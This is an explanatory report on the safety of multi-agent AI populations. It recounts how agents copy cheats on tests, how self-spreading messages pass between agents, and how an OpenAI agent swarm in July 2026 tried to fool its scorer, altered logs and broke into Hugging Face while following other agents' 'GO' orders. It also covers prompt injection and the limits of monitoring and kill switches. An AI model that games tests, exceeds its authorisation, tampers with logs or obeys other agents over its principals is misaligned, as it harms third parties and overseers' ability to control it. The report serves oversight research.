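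Groups of agents can also develop conventions without a leader. According to Hashemi and colleagues, *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) showed this and found that a committed minority could switch the whole population to a different convention. That could be useful if a few careful agents stick to a safer practice, but a company that controls enough agents could use the same effect for its own benefit.

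### Why do copies of one model fail together?

Agents can make the same mistake at the same time without passing it to one another. Copies of one model have the same training and often the same instructions, so an input that misleads one will probably mislead many. Wu and colleagues list shared prompts and common model versions among the reasons failures can cluster.

Clustering makes rare failures less frequent but larger. Suppose the 10,000 tasks come in 100 batches of 100, and each batch uses one set of instructions. If one set in 10,000 misleads every agent that reads it, the expected number of failures is still one. But the chance of any failure falls from 63% to about 1%, and when a set does mislead, 100 agents fail together. A company could run such a system for months without trouble and conclude that it was safe.

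In the first round of Vaid's experiments, 33% of team agents cheated. The shared record was still empty, so they can't have copied anyone. Vaid traced the cheating to one sentence in the instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated when their instructions included that sentence. Without it, 4 of 68 agents with an empty record cheated. When many agents in a team cheat, the cause may be their shared instructions, which someone looking for the agent that started it could miss.

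Shared weaknesses also make agreement less informative. If three reviewers each miss 10% of errors independently, all three miss the same error only 0.1% of the time. If they miss exactly the same errors, that rises to 10%. Copies of a model usually fall in between. The reviewer that rejected 171 of 172 cheats in Vaid's experiment ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, the same model that so often copied them. Luna could recognise cheats when assigned to review them, so at least in this case a second copy was a useful check.

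Running agents on different models can slow contagion. If half of the eight contacts in the earlier example run on a model that never adopts the plan, each case causes an average of 0.8 new cases instead of 1.6. This works only if the models have different weaknesses, and models with different names may have been trained similarly. Hashemi and colleagues used a single model in each market, so their results don't show how agents running on different models would behave together.

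### Messages that spread themselves

In the examples so far, agents copied something because it seemed useful. An attacker can also write a message that makes agents pass it on. Two 2024 studies showed early versions of this in simulations, *Agent Smith* with images and *Prompt Infection* with text.

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could also persuade one another to adopt and pass on a belief or goal. In one setting, six agents worked on a shared coding project. In the other, agents met briefly in pairs, and afterwards each kept its files but not the conversation. The researchers used a language model to improve the messages over many attempts, so the results apply to messages designed to spread.

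Some messages spread through long chains of agents. Harmful messages spread less well than harmless ones, such as one about the welfare of whales, and many lost their original meaning as agents paraphrased them. A model's general ability was a poor guide to its resistance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every message in the chain tests, but GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

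Agents passed the message on in 55% of meetings when they had stored it in the file of standing instructions that they read whenever they start. The rate was only 17% when they had stored it in another file, mostly because they never mentioned it. Developers could reduce this risk by not letting agents rewrite their own standing instructions.

Messages spread much less well in a simulated social network, where agents were more suspicious and unrelated posts competed for attention. The researchers also searched activity on Moltbook, a real social network for agents, and found several attempts to spread such messages, but none was very successful. They call the risk "real but currently limited", which seems fair for these models, though attackers will keep trying new messages.

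### What slows the spread, and what does it cost?

The easiest defence is to warn the agents. When Papadopoulos and colleagues added a paragraph about self-spreading ideas to agents' instructions, the agents became almost completely immune, even to messages the researchers had tried to adapt to the warning. Some warned agents also persuaded affected ones to delete the message.

Warnings work best before a bad plan is approved. In one of Vaid's experiments, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning from an honest teammate reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But once the system had marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Vaid therefore recommends running hidden tests before accepting any work. Removing rejected cheats from the shared record might also help, but Vaid hasn't tested this.

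Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent should recheck its authority before acting on an inherited plan, because a history of previous work isn't permission. This would fit well with signed delegation, since a token that covers only a hotel booking doesn't authorize anything else in the plan. They haven't tested how much rechecking would help.

Checking messages is more expensive. Xie and colleagues built a filter that divides each message into separate claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. It passes on those that match and returns contradictions to the sender. New claims go forward with a warning or to a fact-checker, depending on how strict the setting is. They compared it with other defences in tests where someone had planted a false claim:

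| Defence | Usable results without the false claim | Tokens per such result | Time per such result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents check their own work | 32% | 12,749 | 92 seconds |
| A filter on whole messages | 11% | 19,902 | 99 seconds |
| Rules about who may contact whom | 16% | 13,323 | 65 seconds |
| Claim filter, fast setting | 88% | 21,227 | 150 seconds |
| Claim filter, balanced setting | 91% | 30,844 | 180 seconds |
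| Claim filter, strict setting | 93% | 57,610 | 218 seconds |

The filter on whole messages kept the false claim out of 79% of final results, but usually by stopping the work, so only 11% were both usable and free of the claim. This defence would look quite good in a security test that counted only successful attacks.

The fast setting looks like the best choice, because the strict one used nearly three times as many tokens to get five more good results in a hundred. But the researchers checked claims against a knowledge base they had built themselves, and a company often won't have a reliable source to check against. Most real messages also don't contain a planted falsehood, so much of this checking would bring no benefit in ordinary work.

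To work, the filter also had to block false claims or send them back. When the researchers kept the checks but removed that step in a separate test, only about 3% of runs avoided the false claim, compared with 2% without any defence.

In Hu and colleagues' study, AI reviewers blocked most cheats but also rejected some genuine solutions. Most reviewers became worse at catching cheats when they could see that the code had passed the original test, so a reviewer should judge the work before seeing its score.

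Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, found a similar trade-off when they simulated an attacker that took over one agent in a team. Their defences reduced the spread of malicious instructions but also tended to make the agents worse at working together, which is the "tax" in the title. The trade-off arises because an agent that contacts four colleagues instead of eight spreads fewer bad plans but also fewer useful facts. The pairs of coding agents described earlier already ignored too much of what their partners told them, and more suspicion could make that worse.

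The performance lost by making agents more secure doesn't seem to be fixed, however. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) compared 13 ways of organising agents in web browsing, desktop work and coding. The pattern of connections that was safest in one setting was the riskiest in another, and a system's security wasn't correlated with its performance. A company can't assume that a slower team of agents is safer. It may find a design that improves both security and performance, but it would have to test it on its own kind of work.

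## What happened when large groups of agents organised themselves?

In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep separate found each other, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and divided work among themselves. About 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face, though no person had asked them to.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed account. Two of the three work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI published the other main source, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on the same day, along with a longer technical report.

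### A request for a missing file

The messages began two months earlier, on 12 May, when an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It guessed that another agent might have the file, so it left a note requesting it on an internal service that supplied software packages to many agents. Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own, according to OpenAI's technical report. By late May they were also sharing ways to reach the internet.

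OpenAI trains some models to hand work to each other through an official tool, and it believes they kept doing so in tasks where the tool was switched off. When it later searched its training records, it found that serious cases, such as agents sharing data they shouldn't have, became more common during one of the training runs for the main model in the attack. This makes OpenAI's explanation plausible, but Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate it.

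In early July OpenAI rebuilt the service after a crash, which erased the notes. On 7 July it restarted a security test called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent must use a known flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents with some safeguards switched off, to measure their full capabilities. Most of the agents that later attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased model trained to be very persistent, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

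Some of the tasks were probably impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898, yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their new message board came from those 198. The unsolved tasks therefore came up

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

times as often, task for task, as the others. Agents mostly went looking for help when they were stuck.

### Five days in July

On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task posted a request for ideas. It called itself PHASEONE10841, after the task. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

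Within hours the agents had found a shortcut to the flags. But some had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check *how* they had got each flag. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and stopped. The false claim spread through the group, and most of the group's work went into trying to fool the scorer, with hundreds of agents spending days on it.

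On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed online, and shared them. The agents were looking for records of other test runs at Hugging Face that might reveal how the scorer worked. Early the next morning the same agent found a way to read files from Hugging Face's servers, and another agent confirmed it. The share of agents on the board that took part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. By the end, the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI.

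Many of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at about 01:30 on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process ended them, but couldn't identify it.

### Who noticed?

People saw parts of this several times before anyone understood it:

| Date | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July crash didn't know how much the agents were communicating |
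| 27 June | An alert led OpenAI's staff to the message board | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 4–5 July | The agents' traffic crashed the package service | OpenAI closed some security holes, rebuilt the service and restarted testing |
| 13 July | Hugging Face was dealing with an intrusion | It locked the agents out, and told the public on 16 July |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems, where agents had broken into a research cluster | OpenAI stopped the tests and connected them to Hugging Face the next day |

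OpenAI made that connection 69 days after the first note. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a forum post, argues that the public might never have heard of the incident if Hugging Face hadn't spoken up. OpenAI would probably have discovered the agents anyway, because its own monitoring raised the 19 July alert, but it is harder to judge whether the company would have told anyone.

### How did the agents divide the work?

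About ten hours after the first message, a new agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger computing budget. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes, and the new agent began assigning work. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board. Agents that accepted an assignment often passed on parts of it, creating a delegation chain for work that no principal wanted done. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, 9 had received work that traced back to this coordinator.

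The other 90% of assignments came from elsewhere, so the group didn't depend on a single leader. When the attack on Hugging Face began, different agents coordinated it.

The agents also made rules for sharing equipment. An agent could "own" a file, call a HOLD to stop others from changing it, or VETO a plan. In one case, a shared file disappeared and its owner didn't answer. Another agent looked up what the group had done in a similar case, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later thanked it. The rules didn't always work this well. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and then went ahead. OpenAI also quotes an agent complaining that its requests to pause had been ignored.

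New conventions spread by copying. The first agent to set up a personal mailbox got no messages. Five hours later a second agent had the same idea, because the main list had become too crowded, and this time other agents slowly adopted it. On 13 July an agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action it hadn't intended. Agents then began to sign messages cryptographically, and 19 of them published keys that day. Nobody vouched for the keys, and at least one agent seems to have trusted a signature without checking it.

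Some of the group's experiments were likely to ruin the task of the agent that ran them. Coordinators assigned recruiters to find volunteers, preferably agents that had nearly used up their budgets. One volunteer tried to delay, and another agent pressed it to keep its promise because the result would help hundreds of others. The volunteer apparently went through with the experiment.

The agents on the board had tasks of their own, but shared discoveries freely even when they gained nothing. In the one-off social dilemmas described earlier, by contrast, newer models told to maximise their own points nearly always defected. The agents on the board may have helped partly because they had little to lose, as several with impossible tasks wrote. But one volunteer still had a very large budget left.

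Wijk and colleagues believe the group achieved things that even a very long-running single agent could not have, but they had no comparison group to test this. The Cooperative AI Foundation cites results from Anthropic in which coordinated agents found about as many software vulnerabilities as agents working independently with the same amount of computing. It adds that coordination probably helps more in a real attack than in a search for vulnerabilities, since many agents can act before the defenders respond.

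### What did agents write about taking part?

Many agents recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task. One noted this and then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons. Of the 100, 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 wanted solutions or records of other runs, while only 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent and 21 mentioned helping others. The researchers didn't have time to check the labels carefully, but the results suggest that most agents joined because they thought the attack would help with the test, and that orders and loyalty mattered less.

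However, an order from one agent could decide what another did. One agent wrote that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. Neither agent had any authority over Hugging Face's systems.

Some agents refused to take part, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical". Another agent proposed to the group that they email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. A third vetoed the email as social engineering, and the agent that had proposed it obeyed. The agent that vetoed the email had also found the exposed credentials and the first flaw in Hugging Face's servers.

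No agent is known to have warned a person. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it. One wrote that reporting exposed credentials wasn't its task. Others saw no easy way to reach anyone and didn't look for one, and some posted their concerns to the message board instead. The test had no obvious route for reporting a problem, which may partly explain the lack of warnings, but it can't explain why so few agents considered giving one.

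### How good is the evidence?

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July, so their report doesn't cover how the behaviour arose in training or the later break-in at OpenAI itself. OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't public, and it limited the report to 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing. They also acknowledge that they made some drafting decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators.

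They had no access to the main model, so they couldn't rerun events to see, for example, whether an agent with a solvable task would have joined. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack, to read most of the material. Sol made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, which could make the group look more impressive or better coordinated than it was.

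The figure of over 90% doesn't show how an ordinary agent would behave, because it covers only 533 agents that were active on the board during the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so well under a tenth of them ever used the board. Those that did were probably already looking for ways to cheat.

The two reports also seem to disagree about whether agents succeeded in altering the logs of their own actions, which they tried to do mainly to fool the scorer. OpenAI's technical report says that none of the attempts OpenAI saw affected the logs its graders or monitors use. Wijk and colleagues found altered entries in about 7% of their transcripts, all of them small and obvious tests, but they can't rule out more skilful changes that they missed. The two reports may be describing different logs.

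### A warning or an engineering failure?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, suggests in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face* that this incident may be the clearest warning shot people ever get. Six months earlier, the typical known case of cheating was a single agent editing a test. To Cotra, going from there to a thousand agents running joint projects feels like more than half the distance to an AI takeover. After another jump of that size, agents might try to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, and Cotra expects them to be capable of this within about six months.

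That forecast covers a first foothold. A takeover would also require newer models to join in, monitoring to fail, and the company to hand over more and more of its work. "Half the distance" is hard to interpret because nobody has a scale for it. The agents in July also made little effort to hide from people. Cotra answers that they could easily have hidden if they had been trying to fool people instead of a scorer.

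Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, argues in AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test* that basic engineering would have prevented the incident, and that talk of autonomous agents lets OpenAI avoid responsibility. In *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue*, Newport also blames sloppiness, and adds that agents in this test are designed to break into servers.

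OpenAI's findings support the first point. When it later ran ExploitGym with the instructions and software it uses in its products, the tendency to break into other systems dropped by a factor of more than 100. Newport's second point looks weaker now that the August reports are out. Poor security explains how the agents could get in, but not why so many decided to try when their instructions allowed them to exploit only one flaw in one program and many of them knew that Hugging Face was off limits.

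People also disagree about how to describe the agents. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described them as "civilizations" whose members felt frustration and sacrificed themselves. The Korea Times' *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (2026) objects that neither report uses that word. Goedecke, in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, replies that we can better predict what agents do by treating them as human-like. Both could be right, since a description can predict an agent's behaviour well without being true of what happens inside it.

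Rao draws a more useful distinction in an essay written with AI assistance. The agents clearly made their own plans and to some extent organised themselves, but there is no evidence that they invented their own goal. They were still trying to pass a test that people had given them. The Cooperative AI Foundation concedes that this group kept to a modest goal, but it expects later groups to be more ambitious because an agent with a bigger goal needs more help.

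### A wiki, a social network and a live test

OpenAI's agents had also used a public wiki, DSEWiki, as a message board. The blog Lawyers, Guns & Money reports that this happened on a German wiki before the attack on Hugging Face and that OpenAI at first kept it secret. Changing the permissions on an internal service would not have stopped the agents from doing this, because a public wiki is designed for strangers to edit.

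Other companies' models have done something similar. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, copies of Claude Mythos 5 coordinated across separate runs through public code repositories in a security test by the UK AI Security Institute, and some used accounts that other copies had created.

Moltbook, a social network for agents, opened in late January 2026 and soon claimed about 1.5 million registered agents, some of which posted about founding religions or resenting people. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people owned those accounts, an average of 88 each, and that the site had no way to check whether an agent or a person had written a post. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) used the timing of posts to distinguish agents from people, because agents left alone tended to post at regular intervals. It traced none of the six viral episodes it examined to a clearly autonomous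 agent. The most famous posts are therefore poor evidence of what agents do by themselves, though this doesn't show what share of all posts people wrote.

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues (2026) gave agents email, a shared chat server, lasting memory and control of a computer. Twenty researchers then used them for two weeks, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes as attackers. The paper describes eleven cases of failure. Agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, revealed private information, accepted false identities as real and passed unsafe practices to one another. Some reported that they had finished a job when they hadn't. The researchers chose these cases because they were instructive, so the cases don't show how often such failures happen.

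The agents' aims differed a lot. OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test, those in *Agents of Chaos* were mostly doing what somebody had asked, and on Moltbook it was often unclear whether an aim came from the agent or its owner. People noticed problems fastest where they had set up the channel themselves. Shapira's team was watching from the start, and anyone could read Moltbook. At OpenAI the channel was inside a service built for another purpose, and even the staff who saw the messages didn't realise how much they mattered.

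### A protocol of their own

None of these groups needed A2A or any other standard. OpenAI's agents started with a place where one agent could write and another could read, and within five days they had names, addressed messages, mailboxes, task owners and signatures. A2A's designers had provided for several of the same needs.

Making A2A safer would therefore not have stopped them. A company that monitors only the official traffic between its agents would have missed the whole exchange. To know which agents can communicate, it has to consider every service they share, including those nobody thinks of as a messaging system.

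The agents at OpenAI weren't using a standard, so the incident can't show whether one would have helped or made such a group more likely. But it suggests that some safety features can help attackers as well as defenders. The agents adopted signatures because false identities were disrupting their work, and reliable signatures from the start would probably have made the attack better organised.

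## How can people watch and stop a population of agents?

How well people can watch and stop agents depends a lot on who runs them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face all ran on OpenAI's systems, so the company could in principle have read every message and stopped every agent. If 40 different companies had run them, nobody could have done either.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings. In the first, one organisation governs every agent. In the second, several organisations share a set of rules, which they either negotiate or accept from a platform such as an online marketplace. In the third, agents interact with unfamiliar agents on the open internet and nobody is in charge.

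| Setting | Who can see the messages? | Who can stop an agent? | What can nobody do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs all agents | The organisation, if it records them | The organisation | Read everything as fast as the agents write it |
| Several organisations share rules | Each member sees its own agents' exchanges, and a platform sees what passes through it | Each member can stop its own agents, and a platform can shut any agent out | Inspect another member's agent without its consent, or undo a completed deal alone |
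| Nobody is in charge | Each party sees only its own exchanges | Each party can stop only its own agents | Stop agents on every platform, or make all of them identify themselves |

Shutting an agent out of a platform is weaker than stopping it, because its owner can keep running it elsewhere.

Most companies seem to be in the first setting. Reid and colleagues consulted people in insurance, finance, online retail and start-ups in mid-2026, and found that companies had several agents but rarely connected them on purpose. However, a company can leave the first setting without noticing. If a customer sends an AI assistant to a help desk built for humans, the company is dealing with an agent it doesn't control. OpenAI's agents left the first setting by themselves when they began to post on a public wiki.

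### Why isn't it enough to watch each agent?

Suppose a shop's website can handle 5,000 requests a minute, and a rule limits each visiting agent to 30. If 300 agents send 20 each in a minute, they all obey the rule, but the site gets 6,000 requests and goes down. Somebody who checks the agents one at a time will find nothing wrong, because the problem only shows up when their requests are added together.

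In other cases the agents react to each other's effects. Reid and colleagues imagine many shopping agents looking for the cheapest insurance. When one insurer cuts its price slightly, all the agents switch to it at once. The insurer can't handle the demand and raises its price, so the agents all move to the next insurer, which also raises its price. The market never settles, even though each agent is getting its user a good deal.

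In the AI Village, a public experiment, agents from several AI companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025 OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. Claude Sonnet looked for the list, couldn't find it, and created an empty file with its name. Other agents then took the file as proof that the list existed, and four agents spent four days searching for it. Creating an empty file is harmless, so a monitor that watched only Sonnet would have had little reason to raise an alarm.

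People watching this group repeatedly told the agents that there was no list, but the agents kept looking until a person stepped in and ended the search. Telling agents that they are wrong may therefore not be enough to stop them.

### Fifty messages among 70,000

Suppose a group of agents sends 70,000 messages, roughly as many as OpenAI's agents did in July, and 50 of them reveal a harmful plan. If staff read a random 1% of the messages, each revealing message has a 99% chance of going unread. The chance that they read at least one is

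1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39.

To raise this to 95%, they would have to read about 5.8% of the messages, or roughly 4,100. They would also have to pick messages individually rather than by conversation. Whole conversations are easier to understand, but if all 50 messages are in one conversation, a 1% sample of conversations has only a 1% chance of including them.

An automated detector can read everything. Suppose it flags 80% of the revealing messages and 1% of the harmless ones. It then raises 40 correct alarms and

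69,950 × 0.01 ≈ 700

false ones, so only about 5% of its alarms are real. This is still far better than the random sample, which takes almost as much reading and contains half a revealing message on average. A reviewer who went through the alarms in random order would reach the first real one after about 18.

The bigger problem is false alarms when the agents aren't planning anything. If they send 70,000 harmless messages a day, the detector wrongly flags 700 of them. Reviewing these at two minutes each takes 23 hours, or about a day's work for three people. After a month, the reviewers have dismissed 21,000 alarms without finding anything, and they may well dismiss the next 40 even if those are real.

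A second automated check would help. If it keeps 90% of the real alarms and 5% of the false ones, reviewers get 36 real alarms and 35 false ones. But this assumes that the two checks make different mistakes, which is doubtful if they run on the same model.

Some messages also can't be understood on their own. In July one agent persuaded another to continue an attack by posting "GO" with a deadline. A detector would have to read what came before to know what "GO" referred to.

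### Reviewers who can't keep up

Reid and colleagues describe several ways a heavy workload weakens review. People start to trust automated results and stop forming their own view. Repeated requests tire them until they approve by reflex, and over time they may lose the skills the job requires. All this can happen before anything visibly goes wrong, so a clean record doesn't show that the reviewers are paying attention.

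A company can test its reviewers by adding known mistakes to the queue and counting how many they catch. Reid and colleagues also suggest setting a maximum workload for each reviewer. When the workload exceeds that limit, the company must slow its agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. This seems sensible, but it gives up some of the speed that made agents attractive, and a competitor without such a limit would be faster.

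There isn't much evidence about how people oversee agents at work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who regularly use coding agents. The developers set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent, watched it run and reviewed the result. But they settled for efficient rather than perfect oversight, for example by taking passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

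That shortcut fails when an agent has learned to cheat on the tests, as many agents did in the experiments on copied cheating. The interviews covered few people, and 12 of them worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. But most of those interviewed were experienced programmers at well-resourced companies, so other users probably don't do better. Laws such as the EU's AI Act require human oversight of high-risk systems. Dhanorkar and colleagues object that such rules assume oversight is feasible without examining what it involves.

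### Whose agent was it?

After finding a harmful action, a reviewer has to identify the agent's principal. This can fail even inside one company, because several employees may share the agent's account, or the agent may serve many people without recording which of them it was serving. Reid and colleagues think existing technology can fix these problems. Identifying the principal is harder across companies because each company's records cover only its own systems.

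Investigators can't always identify a culprit from a complete record either. When 300 agents with different principals overload a website, each principal is responsible for one three-hundredth of the traffic, and none of them broke a rule. Reid and colleagues call this *diffuse causation* and say that investigators can attribute the harm only to the whole group.

The principal may also know very little about why its agent failed. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes a supply chain in which one company trains a model, others adapt it, another uses it, and none of them has a complete picture of the system. The paper concludes that supervision after the event no longer manages risk well, which is a reason to want tools that work while agents are running.

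### Activity records

An activity record lists what each agent received, did and passed on. To combine their records after an incident, companies need a common format and common names for the agents. Reid and colleagues propose that each company sign its own part. Suppose a travel agent's record shows that it cancelled a booking at noon, but the hotel's record shows no cancellation. The signatures stop either company from quietly changing its record later, though they don't show which record is right.

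Records help investigators, who relied on transcripts to reconstruct the attack in July. But a large group of agents produces more records than people can read. Records also leave out any channel that nobody thought to record, and agents may tamper with any records they can reach.

Companies may also refuse to share these records because they contain customers' data and business secrets. Sharing less may be enough for some purposes. In a 2025 trial by Swift, the bank messaging network, 13 banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. The result is encouraging, but banks already have long experience of working together under common rules.

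### Agent identifiers

An identifier has to name the individual running agent, not just the model. If a company runs 500 copies of one model and one misbehaves, an investigator can't tell from the model's name which copy it was. The identifier also has to be linked to a principal, and a trusted party has to vouch for that link.

The technical standards for identifying agents are mature, but Reid and colleagues find no widely trusted issuer of identifiers on the open internet. A company that sells agents can issue identifiers to its own customers, but it has little reason to do so for agents that people run themselves. The closest precedent is Let's Encrypt, which gives websites free certificates for encrypted connections and became almost universal, but nobody has the funding and authority to do the same for agents.

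Withdrawing an identifier is also difficult because, without a central service, there is no reliable way to tell everyone that a credential is no longer valid. The usual solution is to issue credentials that expire quickly. If a credential lasts an hour, a rogue agent can misuse it for an hour at most, but an honest agent on a 30-day job has to renew its credential 720 times.

Identifiers help people trace harm more than prevent it. An agent with a valid identifier can still cause harm, as with the signed delegation described earlier.

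### Automated monitors

According to TechSpot, OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. If staff can't rule out a breach within another 30 minutes, they must pause the activity. The monitoring is expected to use about 20% as much computing as the models being monitored. A large AI company may accept that expense, but a small business that runs agents on a thin margin might not.

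A platform can also monitor the whole group, for instance by looking for sellers that change their prices together or by mapping which agents influence which. This might catch tacit collusion, where no single message is suspicious. But prices also rise together when every seller's costs go up, so the platform needs data on costs as well as prices. On the open internet, the agents don't share a platform, so nobody can collect the data.

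Messages may also become harder to monitor if agents drift towards abbreviations and private conventions. Agents may do this because it is more efficient, even if none of them is trying to hide anything. A company can require a plain-language summary with each message, but the summary may not match what the agents agreed.

### Testing groups before release

Hammond and colleagues warned in 2025 that developers test AI systems in isolation, although the systems will soon interact. Testing this way can miss a lot of bad behavior. In the experiments on copied cheating, a model that rarely cheated alone nearly always cheated after it saw a teammate's cheat that had been accepted.

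Reid and colleagues recommend starting with a few agents in a closed environment and gradually adding more. Testers should also deliberately cause failures, such as by removing an agent or corrupting a message, to see whether the group recovers. Companies that know whose agents theirs will meet can enter them in a joint test. If a company doesn't know this, it has to simulate agents that its own might plausibly meet.

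Thirty kinds of agent can form 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three. Agents don't behave the same way every time, so a tester who wanted to run each group of three 20 times would need 81,200 runs. Testers therefore have to choose the groups that seem most likely to cause trouble.

The results also go out of date. An agent that books restaurant tables might pass a test against five rivals and then, six months later, compete with dozens of new ones. A test that finds nothing harmful doesn't prove that the group is incapable of harm, especially if agents behave differently when they are being tested. Group tests are still worth doing because they can find problems that tests of single agents can't.

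### Limits on contact

A group of 100 agents has 4,950 possible pairs. If a company divides them into ten teams of ten and lets one agent from each team talk to the representatives of the other teams, only 495 pairs can communicate directly. Monitors then have fewer connections to watch, and bad plans spread more slowly.

The limit works only if it covers every channel. The agents in July were supposed to be separate, but they could all write to a service that supplied software packages. A limit also has to hold when someone tries to widen it. Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration in which researchers at Zenity Labs used prompt injection to make an agent set up a new Telegram connection and take messages from an attacker's bot. This would have been much harder if the agent could contact only the services on a list it couldn't edit.

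Reid and colleagues suggest giving agents that deal with strangers narrow goals and few tools. A customer service agent that can only answer questions from a catalogue can't do much damage, whoever contacts it. But it can't fix an unusual problem either, so this option won't suit a company that wants a flexible assistant.

### How fast can a company stop its agents?

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes central software the company has built to track every research job in which a model produces output, including training and tests of agents. The software can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the software itself goes down, the models' output stops too. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) includes it in a wider set of measures, such as containing models during research and monitoring them closely once staff use them.

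The 35 seconds begin when somebody decides to stop the job. If an alert takes 30 minutes and staff take another 30 to assess it, the switch accounts for only about 1% of the delay. Agents can do a lot in that hour. In July their new message board received about 400 messages an hour in its first three hours. An hour would still be a big improvement, since OpenAI didn't connect its agents to the attack until more than a week after it began.

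Stopping one agent may leave others running. Suppose a coordinator starts five agents and each of them starts five more. If a company stops only the coordinator, the other 30 keep running. Reid and colleagues recommend that a stop order pass down to every agent that the stopped one created. As a backup, each agent should have a time limit, so any agent the order misses eventually shuts down.

A company may also want to withdraw a permission without stopping the agent. In one hypothetical example, a buyer mistakenly lets an agent spend up to $20,000 on servers, then lowers the limit to $10,000. The agent checked its limit only at the start of a negotiation that lasted several days, so it closes a deal above the new limit. It should have checked again just before committing.

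Halting agents doesn't undo what they have already done. The seller may have shipped the servers, and leaked data can't be taken back. A sudden stop can also cause harm. If an agent is moving a traveller to a different hotel and stops after cancelling the first room, the traveller is left without a room. A good stop procedure would therefore include telling somebody which jobs were unfinished.

### Why is there no switch across companies?

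OpenAI can stop its research jobs because it controls the computers that run them. No company has that power over another company's agents, and people can run agents on their own machines with downloaded models.

Companies could get around part of this problem by agreeing that each will stop its own agents when it receives a valid alert. Stock exchanges pause trading in a crisis, and security teams at different organisations already coordinate their response to attacks. But Reid and colleagues find that no standards body has brought the operators of agent systems together to coordinate in a similar way.

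The operators would have to agree on who may raise the alert and what evidence is enough. If a false alarm stopped deliveries to a thousand shops, somebody would have to pay for the losses, and it is unclear whether the law would protect the operator who raised it. Operators who fear a lawsuit will tend to wait, which is dangerous when an emergency moves as fast as software.

A universal switch would also be dangerous. An attacker who took control of it could shut down every agent, including those run by hospitals and banks, and a government could use it against its critics. Separate switches with a common alert system seem safer, although they would be slower and some operators would ignore the alert.

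### Designing the environment instead

Even if nobody can control all the agents, people might still control the systems through which agents interact. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues (2025) propose shared systems outside the agents. These would link actions to agents and their principals, for example through identifiers; shape how agents interact, for example through channels reserved for agents; and detect and repair harm, for example by reversing an agent's mistaken transaction. They compare this infrastructure to HTTPS, which lets people send a card number to an unfamiliar website without anyone reading it on the way.

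Tomašev and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that very general abilities may first appear in a group of agents with different skills, rather than in a single system. Safety work on each agent separately would then miss the group, which would be more capable than any single system. They propose controlled markets in which agents trade under rules, with records, reputations and human oversight.

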